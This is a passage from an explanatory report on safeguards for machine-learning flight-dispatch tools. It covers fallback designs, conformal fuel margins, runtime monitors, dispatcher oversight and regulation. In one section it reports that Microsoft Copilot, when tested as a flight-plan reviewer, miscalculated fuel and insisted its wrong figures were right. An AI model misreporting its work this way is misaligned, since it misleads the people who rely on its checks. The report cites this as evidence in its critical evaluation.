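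An alternate can satisfy the rules and still be unavailable. The AAIB (2025) investigated a Boeing 787 that landed at Birmingham with less than its final reserve after its nominated alternate had refused it for lack of capacity. *Ryanair 737 lands with just minutes of fuel after three go-arounds* (Haynes, 2026) describes a similar case from October 2025, during Storm Amy. The crew had loaded extra fuel for the storm, but wind shear forced them to abandon two approaches to Prestwick. Manchester, their preferred alternate, then refused them because of a breakdown in communication at the airport. After wind shear also forced them to abandon an approach to Edinburgh, they eventually landed at Manchester with 363 kilograms of fuel, against a required reserve of about 1,100.

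Checking that the plan names a legal alternate would not help prevent such refusals. A checker that covered the whole airline could at least count how many of the airline's flights relied on the same alternate. But it would have no data on other airlines' flights, and Manchester had already accepted 19 diversions that day.

### Falling back to a simpler plan

When a suggestion fails a check, the dispatcher needs another plan quickly. Runtime assurance prepares for this by letting a complex component operate only while a simpler, verified one is ready to take over. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains the best-known version. A high-performance controller, which nobody can guarantee is safe, runs the system until a monitor detects a problem and switches to a safe controller that usually performs less well. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical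 Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose is to limit the learned component's authority without having to verify it completely.

In an operations centre, the learned tool would suggest a route and the constraint checker would act as the monitor. If the route failed the check, the dispatcher would get one of the airline's prepared routes, or a conventional optimiser's route with a standard allowance for delay. The dispatcher can make the switch personally because there are minutes to do it, whereas a flight controller may have to switch in a fraction of a second.

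The fallback only helps if a check fails, so the plan with 11,300 kilograms would never trigger it. A line of storms that makes the learned tool fail may also lie across the prepared routes, so the fallback may be least useful when dispatchers have to replan dozens of flights at once.

A crude monitor causes a different problem by rejecting good plans. For example, a monitor that demanded 30 minutes of delay fuel for every flight to Boston would reject many sensible plans on clear days. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. They let the monitor use the learned component's outputs, which designers normally prohibit, and work out the conditions under which this remains safe.

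A fuel checker could do something similar by letting the learned forecast raise the delay allowance but never lower it. If the standard allowance is 15 minutes and the tool predicts 25, the checker requires 25. If the tool predicts 4, the checker still requires 15. This protects the flight from some bad forecasts, but the airline gives up the savings from carrying less fuel on quiet days. To lower the allowance safely, the airline needs evidence of how accurate the forecasts are.

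### Replay on past days

An airline can get some of that evidence before any dispatcher sees the tool. In a replay, developers give the tool the information that was available at, say, 06:00 on a past day and compare its forecasts with what happened. They can test several years of flights this way, but they must leave out later information. If they supply the weather that occurred instead of the forecast issued that morning, the tool will look better than it is.

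In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out a programme for testing a learned predictor of aircraft movements over the UK. The Alan Turing Institute and NATS, the country's main air traffic control provider, are developing the predictor, which adds learned corrections to a standard physical model of aircraft performance. The researchers first replay recorded flights without making any predictions, to measure the errors that come from the data and from simplifications such as dividing time into six-second steps. They then start the predictor from the same records to separate its errors from those already present.

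The predictor must at least beat the standard physical model, and it must be accurate for each aircraft type and manoeuvre, because a good average can hide poor results for, say, descending 737s. The researchers do not yet claim that it meets these requirements. An airline could test delay forecasts in a similar way, by comparing them with the average wait at the same airport and hour and scoring stormy days separately.

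The true value may be hard to establish even afterwards. In *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forecast how many aircraft each of 30 major US airports can handle. Past records show how many aircraft landed, but an airport that received 20 in a quiet hour might have been able to take 40. The researchers therefore used only periods when the airport seemed to be full, such as when it handled less than 80 percent of the scheduled flights. They chose these thresholds largely by judgement, so a model could match the resulting estimates closely and still be wrong about capacity.

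Wu and colleagues also tested a way to make decisions less dependent on the forecast. Their program for holding flights on the ground looks for a plan that works well even under the worst of a range of outcomes near the predicted ones. When capacity differed from the prediction, it performed up to 15.6 percent better than a program that treated the predicted probabilities as correct.

A replay also cannot show how long a flight would have waited on a route it did not take, or how the tool would change the traffic it is predicting. For example, if the tool had sent 30 flights to the quieter side of Boston, they would have made that side busy.

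### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, the tool makes forecasts from live data, but dispatchers do not see the forecasts. This can reveal problems that a replay misses, such as a data feed that arrives late or uses a different format from the historical records. Keane and colleagues plan to compare live data with historical records for the same period and to issue a warning if the live data fall too far behind.

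Akhtar recommends that each airline compare a model's predictions with outcomes on its own routes before using the predictions to change fuel or routing. A silent trial is a good opportunity to do this. Dispatchers do not see the tool's predictions during the trial, so if they also write down the delay they expect, the airline can compare their independent estimates with the tool's and find out which are better.

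However, a silent trial cannot show how dispatchers will behave once they see the suggestions. It may also be too short to include the conditions that matter most. If a certain kind of storm hits an airport once every two years on average, a 90-day trial has about a 12 percent chance of including one.

### Turning past errors into a fuel margin

Replays and silent trials produce a record of forecast errors. Conformal prediction uses that record to calculate how far wrong the next forecast is likely to be. It works with any model, because it needs only the forecasts and the outcomes.

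Suppose an airline has 199 flights that the developers did not use to train the model. For each flight, it subtracts the predicted wait from the actual wait, so an error of 10 means that the flight waited 10 minutes longer than predicted. It then sorts the errors from smallest to largest. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) gives the formula for choosing one of them. For a bound that should hold 95 percent of the time, it is

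rank = (number of past errors + 1) × 0.95, rounded up

With 199 errors, the rank is 200 × 0.95 = 190. If the 190th smallest error is 26 minutes, the airline adds 26 minutes to each new forecast. This gives a one-sided bound, since it limits only how much longer than forecast the wait could be.

This works because adding the next flight's error to the list makes 200 errors. If that flight is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It therefore has a 190 in 200 chance, or 95 percent, of being among the 190 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 190th smallest of the original errors.

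In the fuel example, the forecast was for no delay, so the bound would be 26 minutes, or 1,040 kilograms. A checker that included this amount would require 12,040 kilograms and reject the plan with 11,300. The 30-minute wait exceeds the bound, so it would still leave the flight short, but by 160 kilograms instead of 900. Under this method, about one flight in 20 should exceed the bound.

Carrying that much extra fuel on every flight would be expensive. *Flight Time Prediction for Fuel Loading Decisions with a Deep Learning Approach* (2020) cites an estimate that airlines already burn 0.70 to 1.04 percent of their fuel to carry contingency and alternate fuel they do not need. A more accurate forecast allows a smaller margin.

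Researchers are also building models that predict a range from the start. *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (2025) presents a model that predicts a distribution of possible landing times for each aircraft near Incheon airport in South Korea, taking into account the other aircraft around it. The model was more accurate than those it was compared with, but it covers only the airspace around the airport, and a dispatcher needs a forecast hours before the aircraft gets there.

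A model that forecasts individual flights poorly can still provide useful bounds. *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces* (2026) presents a model that predicts how much extra energy electric air taxis will use to avoid one another. It explains only about 22 percent of the variation, because much depends on traffic that nobody can foresee before departure. The researchers therefore intend it mainly for setting reserves.

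### Why the margin can fail in rare weather

The 95 percent is an average over days like those in the record. Suppose 90 percent of flights arrive on ordinary days, when the bound holds 99 percent of the time, and 10 percent arrive on stormy days, when it holds only 59 percent of the time. The overall rate is

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.59 = 0.95

The airline gets the 95 percent it asked for, yet 41 percent of flights on stormy days wait longer than the bound.

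One remedy is to vary the margin. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026) compares three ways to set the margin around predicted ambulance travel times: the same margin for every trip, a margin that depends on the trip, and a margin calculated separately for each priority level. An airline could similarly calculate one margin for clear days and another for storms.

Each group then needs enough flights of its own, which are harder to collect for rarer weather. The formula above requires at least 19 past errors for a 95 percent bound, and with exactly 19 the bound is the worst of them. A 99 percent bound requires at least 99. Flights on the same day also share the same weather and queue, so 199 flights from five stormy afternoons provide much less evidence than 199 flights from different days.

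*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that a bound can hold less often than promised when conditions change after the airline collects its errors. The airline can correct for a change in how often storms occur if it can estimate the size of the change. For example, if storms have become twice as common, it can give past stormy days twice the weight. This correction assumes that a given storm causes the same delays as before. If an airport has closed a runway or changed its arrival routes, that assumption fails, and reweighting the old errors will not fix the bound.

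*Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) shows how much accuracy a model can lose outside familiar conditions. The researchers also used a related method to find a short formula for a fuel limit that 90 percent of an airline's Boeing 777 flights should stay within, and 91 percent did. But one input was a measure of speeding that uses the actual flight time, which a dispatcher does not know before departure, so the result does not show how well the formula would work for planning.

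On separate benchmark data, the researchers removed the tenth with the highest values of the most informative input, trained several models on the rest and tested them on the missing tenth. For a delay model, that tenth could be the strongest winds. The 90 percent bounds from an opaque tree-based model missed their target by an average of about 4 percentage points in ordinary tests and 26 on the missing tenth. For the readable formulas, the average miss rose from 5 points to 19.

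### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

If bounds can fail in unfamiliar conditions, it would help to know when conditions are unfamiliar. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors into three types, which they illustrate with software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Each would do a different job for a delay forecast:

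- **Operating conditions.** The monitor checks whether the developers intended the model for this use. It would reject a request for an airport that the model does not cover.
- **Training data.** The monitor compares today's inputs with past ones. It would flag a wind stronger than any in the training data.
- **Model performance.** The monitor looks for signs that the model will be wrong, such as a forecast that jumps from 5 minutes to 40 and back within a few updates.

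The third type is necessary because a model can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of software that recognises traffic signs, which may fail to learn a sign because it appears in only a few training images or because of how the developers tuned the software. Similarly, a delay model may have been trained on a few cases of snow at Boston without learning how snow affects arrivals.

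A monitor also has to check inputs in combination. A 40-knot wind and a busy evening may each be common but never have occurred together in the past data. Keane and colleagues suggest grouping that data into clusters and drawing a boundary around each one, because comparing every new case with tens of millions of old ones could take too much memory and storage. But no monitor of this kind can detect a change that does not affect its inputs. If half the controllers at an airport are off sick and the model has no input for staffing, the monitor will not flag the day as unusual.

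An alarm also gives a dispatcher little idea of how wrong the forecast will be. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines eight supply-chain prediction tasks spanning the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In some, the bounds held almost as often as before, while in others the rate fell by more than 70 percent. Standard detectors correctly found that conditions had changed in all eight, but the strength of their signals was almost unrelated to how far the rate fell. A dispatcher who gets such an alarm, even a weak one, should therefore use a standard delay allowance instead of the forecast's margin.

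### Tracking errors after landing

After each flight lands, the airline can compare the forecast with the actual wait. If it uses a 95 percent bound, about 10 flights in 200 should exceed it. If 20 do, something has probably changed, because independent flights would produce that many by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Flights delayed by the same storm are not independent, so the airline should also count the separate days on which flights exceeded the bound.

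Tracking a model's accuracy can catch gradual problems, such as predictions that get worse as airlines change their schedules. It comes too late for the flights that exposed the problem, and it can miss some of the worst errors. If a flight diverts after waiting 10 minutes to land, the airline never learns how long the full wait would have been. If the airline leaves such flights out, the record will understate the model's errors, and any fuel margin calculated from it will be too small.

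Similarly, the Perth flight's recorded delay was only 400 seconds, or less than 7 minutes, because it declared an emergency and received priority. An automatic comparison would have counted the 10-minute estimate as sufficient. To avoid this, an airline would have to record both the delay that controllers assigned and the actual delay, and mark every diversion and fuel emergency for review.

### Asking another AI to review the plan

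Language models can read a flight plan and comment on it in ordinary words, so they are an obvious candidate for a second check. In *Modern Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Usage in the Airline´s Operational Control Centre*, Chalás and Pazourek (2025) tested Microsoft Copilot on ten flight plans, five of which had planted errors. The work comes from the University of Žilina in Slovakia and a Czech business-jet operator.

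Copilot read most of the data correctly but pointed out no mistakes on its first reading. The researchers then asked it to look for errors, told it to run the further checks it had recommended, and finally guided it towards corrections where it was still wrong. They judged five of the final results correct, four wrong and one questionable. Copilot correctly approved four of the five sound plans but clearly caught only one of the five faulty ones.

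| Planted error | Final result | Could a constraint checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative fuel | Caught | Yes |
| No captain named | Missed | Yes |
| Flight through a military zone | Missed | Yes, with current airspace data |
| Alternate too far from the destination | Missed | Yes, if the airline sets a limit |
| "Direct" entered instead of a route | Questionable | Partly, since some short flights may use it |

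A reviewer that approved every plan would also have scored five out of ten. Copilot left discretionary fuel out of its sums in two cases and insisted that its figures were right. It misread the abbreviation for cabin crew as "captain". It could not obtain valid weather reports and NOTAMs for all the flights, and it judged the flight through the military zone feasible. Its criteria varied from plan to plan, so two plans that passed had not necessarily gone through the same tests.

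Ten plans are too few to measure an error rate, and this version of Copilot, from March 2025, is far behind the AI available in December 2026. Chalás and Pazourek recommend repeating the test with other models. A newer model with access to live data might avoid most of these mistakes, but a constraint checker would still be cheaper and more consistent for catching the errors in the table.

How independent an AI reviewer is depends on what it shares with the planner. Suppose 10 plans in 1,000 are bad and the reviewer misses 10 percent of bad plans. If its misses are unrelated to the planner's errors, an average of 1 bad plan gets through. But suppose 5 of the bad plans result from an outdated arrival schedule that the reviewer also uses, so it misses all 5. If it still misses 10 percent of the other 5, an average of 5.5 bad plans get through. Using another company's model as the reviewer would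 not help if it used the same schedule.

The reviewer can also lose its independence if it is given the planner's forecast first. An airline could have it estimate the delay in the queue at Boston from the weather, the NOTAMs and past waits before giving it that forecast, and alert the dispatcher if the two differ by more than 10 minutes. This would give the dispatcher a second estimate, though agreement would be little evidence that either was right if both models had learned from the same records.

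An AI reviewer is most likely to help when it can use information that the other programs ignore. For example, it might read in a NOTAM that a taxiway closure will slow arrivals, when the delay model has no input for taxiways and the constraint checker has no rule about them. But Akhtar warns that dispatchers who concentrate on flagged flights may check the others less, so a NOTAM that the reviewer missed could go unnoticed.

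## Whether the dispatcher's right to refuse is a sufficient safeguard

Constraint checkers, fuel margins and monitors all cost money. The people behind Flyways have argued that it needs no extra approval because a dispatcher already decides what to do with its suggestions. Buckendorf told Kwon that the software only assists within an existing process, and that people are "really good at" judging the situation. Saleh told Skift that Flyways "isn't mission-critical and is just a decision-support tool", because dispatchers could do their jobs without its recommendations.

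The right to refuse is a valuable safeguard, because a dispatcher who turns down a Flyways route still has a complete and legal plan. But treating it as sufficient assumes that the dispatcher can recognise a bad suggestion, has time to look for one, judges it independently, loses nothing by refusing it and could still plan the flight unaided. It also assumes that somebody else will later catch any mistake the dispatcher misses.

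### Recognising a bad suggestion

In the Boston example, the dispatcher can recompute the suggested route's distance, wind and fuel burn, but not the predicted 4-minute wait. How much this matters depends on what the dispatcher uses the forecast for.

If the dispatcher uses the forecast only to choose between the two routes, and loads fuel for a 14-minute wait either way, a wrong forecast adds only three minutes to the flight and about 120 kilograms to the fuel burned. If the dispatcher also relies on the forecast for delay fuel, and loads enough for only a 4-minute wait, the same error can take 400 kilograms out of the reserve when the flight has to divert. The case for leaving Flyways unapproved is therefore much stronger at an airline that sets its delay fuel without the tool. None of the published accounts of Flyways describes how Alaska's dispatchers set their delay fuel.

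Separate delay fuel does not protect against every bad suggestion. If the software routes a flight toward a storm because it predicts the storm will fade, the flight can still run into trouble with plenty of fuel aboard. In that case, the dispatcher can at least compare the tool's forecast with an official one.

### Time to look

A dispatcher short of time will often do nothing, so it matters what happens when a suggestion goes unreviewed. When American Airlines tried NASA's rerouting tool, dispatchers never reviewed 78 percent of its suggestions, and those suggestions changed no aircraft's route. The airline lost some savings but took on no new risk. Alaska's alerts, in the first year, also left the dispatcher's own plan in place unless the dispatcher changed it.

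A dispatcher has the same legal right to refuse a tool's route whether the tool fills it in at the start or the dispatcher has to actively accept it. But that right protects the flight much less when the route is already filled in, because a dispatcher who does nothing has accepted it. An airline could switch from one arrangement to the other with a software update, without changing the dispatcher's formal authority.

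More suggestions also leave the dispatcher less time to consider each one. If Flyways suggested three changes for each of 20 flights (an invented rate), the dispatcher would get 60 suggestions in a ten-hour shift, or one every ten minutes, on top of planning and monitoring.

### What it costs to refuse

At Alaska Airlines in 2021, a dispatcher who accepted a suggestion had to copy the route into the Jeppesen system, and one who dismissed it was prompted for a reason. Neither step took long, but on a busy shift people tend to choose whatever is quicker.

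Records of refusals could put more pressure on dispatchers to accept suggestions than the clicks do. Each refused suggestion is recorded with the minutes and fuel it would supposedly have saved, and a manager could add these up for each dispatcher. Nobody can calculate a similar total for poor suggestions that dispatchers accepted, because nobody knows how the other route would have gone. If a dispatcher refuses a route and the flight then waits 14 minutes, as the tool predicted, the dispatcher has visibly overruled a correct forecast, whereas a dispatcher who accepts a route that turns out badly can at least say that the tool recommended it.

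There is no published evidence that Alaska or any other airline judges dispatchers by how often they accept a tool's recommendations. In Kang and Hansen's fuel study, dispatchers at one major US airline almost always loaded more fuel than their system recommended, so they evidently felt free to disagree with it. An airline that wants to preserve that freedom could promise not to use acceptance rates in appraisals.

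### Planning when the tool stops

Saleh said in 2021 that dispatchers could carry on without Flyways, but they had been planning without it only months before, and their skills may have faded since. According to Kwon, dispatchers also no longer search many websites for weather and traffic, because Flyways gathers and displays the information. Alek Mead, a manager in Alaska's operations centre, told Rose in 2026 that it puts everything together "in a nice little package". An outage would therefore take away the dispatchers' main display as well as the suggestions.

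Without Flyways, Alaska could still produce legal flight plans with its conventional planning software, but perhaps not fast enough. The airline operates about 1,500 flights a day. If each took five minutes longer to plan, which is a guess, dispatchers would have 125 more hours of work a day, or twelve to thirteen extra ten-hour shifts. Alaska could measure the real figure by switching the tool off for a shift, preferably once on a calm day and once on a stormy one.

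### The people who check after the dispatcher

Wei attributed the light scrutiny of route planning software partly to the FAA's review of the routes. People involved in SMART, the FAA's own system, make a similar case for it. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) reports that one participant described the project as not focused on "safety critical functions". Ryan notes that controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft.

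The people who review a route after the dispatcher are well placed to notice a conflict with other traffic, but not to notice that the predicted wait is too short. A controller who keeps two aircraft apart normally doesn't know how much fuel either has, and doesn't check whether the dispatcher allowed enough for the queue. The captain does check the fuel, but may be working from the same predicted delay. This gap remains even if the airline's tool needs no approval because a dispatcher reviews the route, the route needs less scrutiny because the FAA reviews it, and the FAA's tool isn't critical because controllers keep aircraft apart.

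### What a 32 percent acceptance rate proves

In the Flyways trial, dispatchers accepted 32 percent of the suggestions, so they were not approving everything the computer offered. But the acceptance rate does not show whether they refused the right suggestions.

Take 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are bad, and let dispatchers accept 320 of them. The same total can come about in very different ways:

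| How dispatchers choose | Good suggestions accepted (of 950) | Bad suggestions accepted (of 50) | Difference in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They spot every bad one | 320 | 0 | +34 points |
| Their choices have nothing to do with quality | 304 | 16 | 0 |
| Bad ones look more attractive | 290 | 30 | −29 points |

The last column is the one that matters for safety, and an airline cannot work it out from the overall rate.

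The bottom row may look far-fetched, but a route can look attractive precisely because the forecast is wrong. Imagine ten alternative routes that would all take exactly as long as the dispatcher's own. The tool predicts the saving on each, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 minutes. It then suggests whichever route looks best. If the ten errors are unrelated, the largest of them will average

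1.54 × 5 minutes = 7.7 minutes

where 1.54 is the average highest value among ten random draws from a standard bell curve. The dispatcher sees a saving of nearly eight minutes, and the real saving is zero. Any program that picks the best-looking of many options has this problem, including a conventional optimiser with an uncertain forecast. A dispatcher who accepts only the suggestions with large savings will accept many of the most exaggerated ones. Developers can correct for it by shrinking the predicted savings, if they have good records of past errors.

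The 68 percent that dispatchers did not accept are no easier to interpret, because they may include alerts that dispatchers never considered. Travel Weekly described a choice between accepting an alert and ignoring it. If dispatchers looked at only half the alerts and accepted 64 percent of those, the overall acceptance rate would still be 32 percent, even though they accepted most of the alerts they looked at. Some refusals also had little to do with the quality of the route, because dispatchers turned down some routes that they expected the FAA to reject.

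If dispatchers accepted a growing share of the tool's routes, the tool might have improved, or dispatchers might be checking less. The developers use refusals in training, so they might also have taught the software to suggest the kind of route that dispatchers accept.

### When the dispatcher's choices train the tool

Flyways learns partly from dispatchers' choices and refusals, so their judgement is a less independent check on it. If dispatchers at an airline have always favoured a certain arrival route in the evening, a model trained on their choices will suggest it, and the next dispatcher will find the suggestion sensible because the model learned it from dispatchers with the same preference.

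This copying affects only part of Flyways. A module that learned from recorded delays can contradict the dispatchers' habits, because the length of a delay doesn't depend on what anyone at the airline believed. The developers also filtered the data, which should limit the copying. An airline could measure its extent by asking which modules use past choices and checking whether dispatchers catch fewer errors in suggestions that depend on those modules.

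### One supplier for the airline and the FAA

The second independence problem is that Air Space Intelligence, which makes Flyways, also supplies SMART to the FAA. The company says Flyways already manages more than 40 percent of US air traffic, according to the magazine Flying. "Manages" probably means only that the airlines using Flyways operate those flights, but one company's forecasts may still inform a large share of the country's flight plans.

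If an airline's forecast and the FAA's each miss one long queue in ten, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same queue one time in a hundred. That rises to one time in ten if both forecasts come from the same model.

Flyways and SMART have the same supplier, so they may share models, but no published source appears to confirm that they do. Even if the company built the models separately, both could use the same weather feed or traffic schedule and would then make some of the same mistakes.

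The FAA wants more sharing between itself and airlines. Its *SMART One Pager* lists as a problem that airlines and the agency often plan with "different data sources and timelines", so they may discover conflicts only when an aircraft is at the gate or already in the air. Using the same traffic information should reduce these late discoveries, but comparing two separate estimates can also reveal errors in either one. The FAA could get most of the benefit of sharing and keep some of this protection by exchanging plans and schedules with airlines while keeping a second forecast from another supplier for comparison.

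Dispatchers may also have less power to refuse a SMART suggestion than a Flyways one. In September 2026, three days before SMART's launch, Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026) relayed a Politico report that, after about three months of nearly weekly meetings, airlines still did not know whether they could opt out or whether they had to train staff. The airlines had worried that the tool would increase cancellations, but calmed down when officials said its first use would be limited.

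SMART's alternative routes reach controllers through the FAA's existing channels, so a dispatcher who receives one may not be able to tell it from any other reroute, and has no alert to dismiss. The dispatcher can still decline to release the flight, and the captain can tell a controller that the aircraft cannot accept the route, but both steps are more drastic than ignoring a suggestion on a screen.

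### What European regulators ask

In a September 2026 paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union's aviation safety agency wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" (EASA, 2026). It wants people to have a clear and workable role, with training, alerts and the means to override the system and recover. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. For dispatch, that would mean asking what a dispatcher handling 20 flights can check on a stormy afternoon.

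The same paper proposes a test that applies almost directly to Buckendorf's argument. An approved organisation such as an airline may not need to qualify a tool, meaning formally demonstrate that it is fit for its task, if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's outputs. If safety depends on an output that nobody has verified this way, EASA wants the tool to be qualified, with stricter demands where the risk is greater. Under this test, a dispatcher's review counts only for what the dispatcher verifies. The Boston route's distance and fuel burn would pass because the airline's other software can recalculate them. The predicted wait would not pass if the dispatcher used it to set the fuel.

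EASA also sorts AI by its relationship with the user:

- **Level 0.** The AI gathers or analyses information with no link to decisions.
- **Level 1.** The AI supports a person who gathers information, analyses it or decides.
- **Level 2.** The AI makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3.** The AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

Flyways, as Alaska describes it, would be Level 1. If an airline let the software change a route automatically unless the dispatcher objected within five minutes, the software would become Level 2, even though the dispatcher could still refuse.

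At each level, EASA wants evidence about the learned model as well as its user. Learning assurance, as EASA calls it, includes how developers selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent the conditions of use, and how the model performs on cases it was not trained on. Developers also have to state the conditions of use, keep track of versions and monitor the model in service. On explainability, EASA asks for information about a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the situation requires. A dispatcher would need to know that the plan assumes a 4-minute wait and how uncertain that figure is, but not necessarily how the model works.

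These expectations are mostly guidance so far. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on AI, which covers Levels 1 and 2, in March 2024. It published a proposed third issue in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, which some of Flyways' modules use.

EASA's step towards binding rules is NPA 2025-07, a November 2025 proposal that sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA intends to apply the specifications first to the aviation domains named in Article 108 of the Act, and possibly to others later. Article 108 covers airworthiness, air traffic management and drones, but not airline flight operations, which include dispatch. A European counterpart of SMART would therefore come under the specifications before a European counterpart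 of Flyways did.

Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would put the framework into the rules for each aviation domain. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent AI work does not include such a proposal.

The proposal has drawn demands for stricter limits. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI systems to be open to scrutiny, particularly after a failure. The association considers a system unsuitable if it is a "black box" whose decision-making nobody can understand or track. Applied strictly to dispatch, this standard would rule out a delay forecast built from thousands of decision trees, even if it was far more accurate than a dispatcher's own estimate. EASA's test seems more workable because it allows such a forecast if somebody verifies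 the output or qualifies the tool.

### What applies in the United States

US dispatch rules bind the airline and the dispatcher, whatever software they use, but they set no standard for forecasts made by machine-learning models. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes models that finish learning before they enter service from models that keep learning in use, because testing those once is not enough. Flyways' developers keep training it on dispatchers' responses, so each new version raises the same concern about relying on earlier tests. However, the roadmap is a plan for the FAA's own work and places no duty on airlines.

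The US standards body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are also writing a joint process standard (ARP6983 and ED-324, respectively) for AI in aviation products that need certification or approval. Such standards are not binding by themselves, but a regulator can accept compliance as evidence, and an airline can require it in a contract.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Does it bind a ground-based advisory tool at an airline? |
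|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 108 | In force, applied through aviation rules | No, it does not cover flight operations |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | No, though EASA may extend it |
| EASA's concept papers | Guidance | No |
| FAA's AI roadmap | Plan | No |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Industry standard | Only if a regulator or contract requires it |
| US dispatch rules | Law | They bind the airline and dispatcher, not the software supplier |

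The FAA seems to have enough power. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the agency's authority was generally sufficient to govern AI in aircraft and air traffic control. The study did not focus on dispatch, but the FAA already supervises how airlines exercise operational control. The agency could presumably ask an airline to show how accurate a delay forecast is before dispatchers use it to reduce fuel.

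Vincent Bianco, who covers air traffic control for the industry publication Leeham News, thinks the debate over SMART overlooks what regulators have already settled. In *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, he points out that the FAA approved an AI-augmented collision avoidance system years ago, and that the system takes authority away from controllers in critical moments. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the FAA cannot approve such systems at all.

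ACAS X is a weaker argument for trusting a traffic forecast. It takes its advice from precomputed tables, which developers can test far more thoroughly than a forecast of next week's queue. It also went through formal approval, a step that Saleh said Flyways avoids.

### What dispatchers' organisations and SMART's critics want

Dispatchers' organisations do not oppose these tools outright. In its paper for ICAO, IFALDA grants that AI may be valuable for processing large amounts of data, but it objects to the lack of transparency and to plausible but false outputs, which it calls a "profound risk" in dispatch. The second objection applies mainly to language models, which can invent a NOTAM. A delay forecast cannot do that, though it can still be badly wrong.

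IFALDA asks ICAO to require "validated human override capabilities" for every safety-critical dispatch function. Validation is the most useful part of that request, because most airlines with advisory tools can already say that a dispatcher may override them. To validate the override, an airline would have to give dispatchers faulty plans at a normal workload and count how many they stopped. The federation also wants dispatchers to learn how AI systems fail, which would help them only if suppliers disclose the failures they know about.

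In the US, the Airline Dispatchers Federation's *Artificial Intelligence* takes a more general position. It calls for AI that "augments rather than replaces" the judgement of certificated dispatchers, and for rules that preserve human oversight. Air Space Intelligence and Alaska could both accept this, since neither plans a fully autonomous Flyways. The position does not specify whether a dispatcher should see the route before or after making a plan, or how much evidence a forecast needs.

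The Airline Dispatchers Federation may make its position more specific. In February 2026 the chairman of its committee on new technology was looking for members to draft position papers (Zelman, 2026, *Welcome from the Chairman*). The federation's *ADF Quarterly Update* (2026) describes work with federal advisory and standards bodies on SMART and the tools arriving in dispatch offices. The federation made AI and safety the theme of its annual meeting in September, and two days after SMART's launch it published a bulletin for members on what the system meant for their work.

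Unions have concentrated on dispatchers' working conditions. TTD (2026), a federation of US transport unions, raised concerns with the FAA about dispatchers working from home at Republic Airways and SkyWest Airlines, an arrangement that began during the pandemic with a limit of 20 percent of dispatchers. Its comments are not about AI, but they are relevant to the right to refuse because a dispatcher at home who is unsure about a suggested route has to call a colleague instead of asking the person at the next desk.

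Airlines emphasize better decisions more than limits. IATA expects data sharing and automation to help dispatchers make "informed decisions" about routes, safety and disruptions. Bret Peyton of Alaska told Rose that Flyways "doesn't decide the route or waypoints". Both statements fairly describe the intended use, but they are not evidence of what dispatchers do when a suggestion is wrong.

The objections to SMART are partly about its timetable. The lawmakers who wrote to the FAA in October wanted to know what standards the system had to meet before it was deployed nationwide. The agency announced that deployment a month later. If the FAA published those standards, it would also help dispatchers, who could then see how good the forecasts behind a reroute have to be.

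A mailing-list post, *FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford's comments on May 21, 2026, and January 22*, argues that for many years data will be too inaccurate for SMART to resolve conflicts days ahead. It also says SMART leaves out information airlines need on the day of a flight, such as connections, crew hours and the fuel on board. The post is opinion and gives no test results. If SMART does leave out fuel, the dispatcher may be the only person who can tell that a reroute does not work for a particular flight.

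### Who answers for the plan

Under US rules, the captain and dispatcher are jointly responsible for the release, and the airline is responsible for operational control. None of them can pass that responsibility to a software supplier. The supplier's liability would depend on its contract and ordinary product law, and as of December 2026 no court appears to have ruled on a machine-learning dispatch tool.

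If the Boston flight, with fuel for a 4-minute wait, waits 14 minutes, diverts and lands with less than its reserve, much would depend on whether the longer wait was reasonably foreseeable, going by the FAA's 2005 interpretation. The dispatcher could say that the forecast was the best information available, but the FAA could reply that records of past waits in similar weather were available too.

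If the screen gave a range of up to 25 minutes, the dispatcher knew that the wait might be longer and would have to explain the fuel load. If the software calculated that range but the screen left it out, the dispatcher had no way of knowing, though the airline could have asked for the range. An airline should not be able to protect itself by showing its dispatchers less information.

IFALDA wants ultimate responsibility and authority to stay with certified people. That protects the dispatcher's role but also exposes dispatchers to blame for forecasts they could not examine. One of the questions EASA suggests for regulators is who remains responsible when automation is advanced. The user of an advisory tool may know less about the forecast than anyone else involved, yet people can easily assume that the user is responsible.

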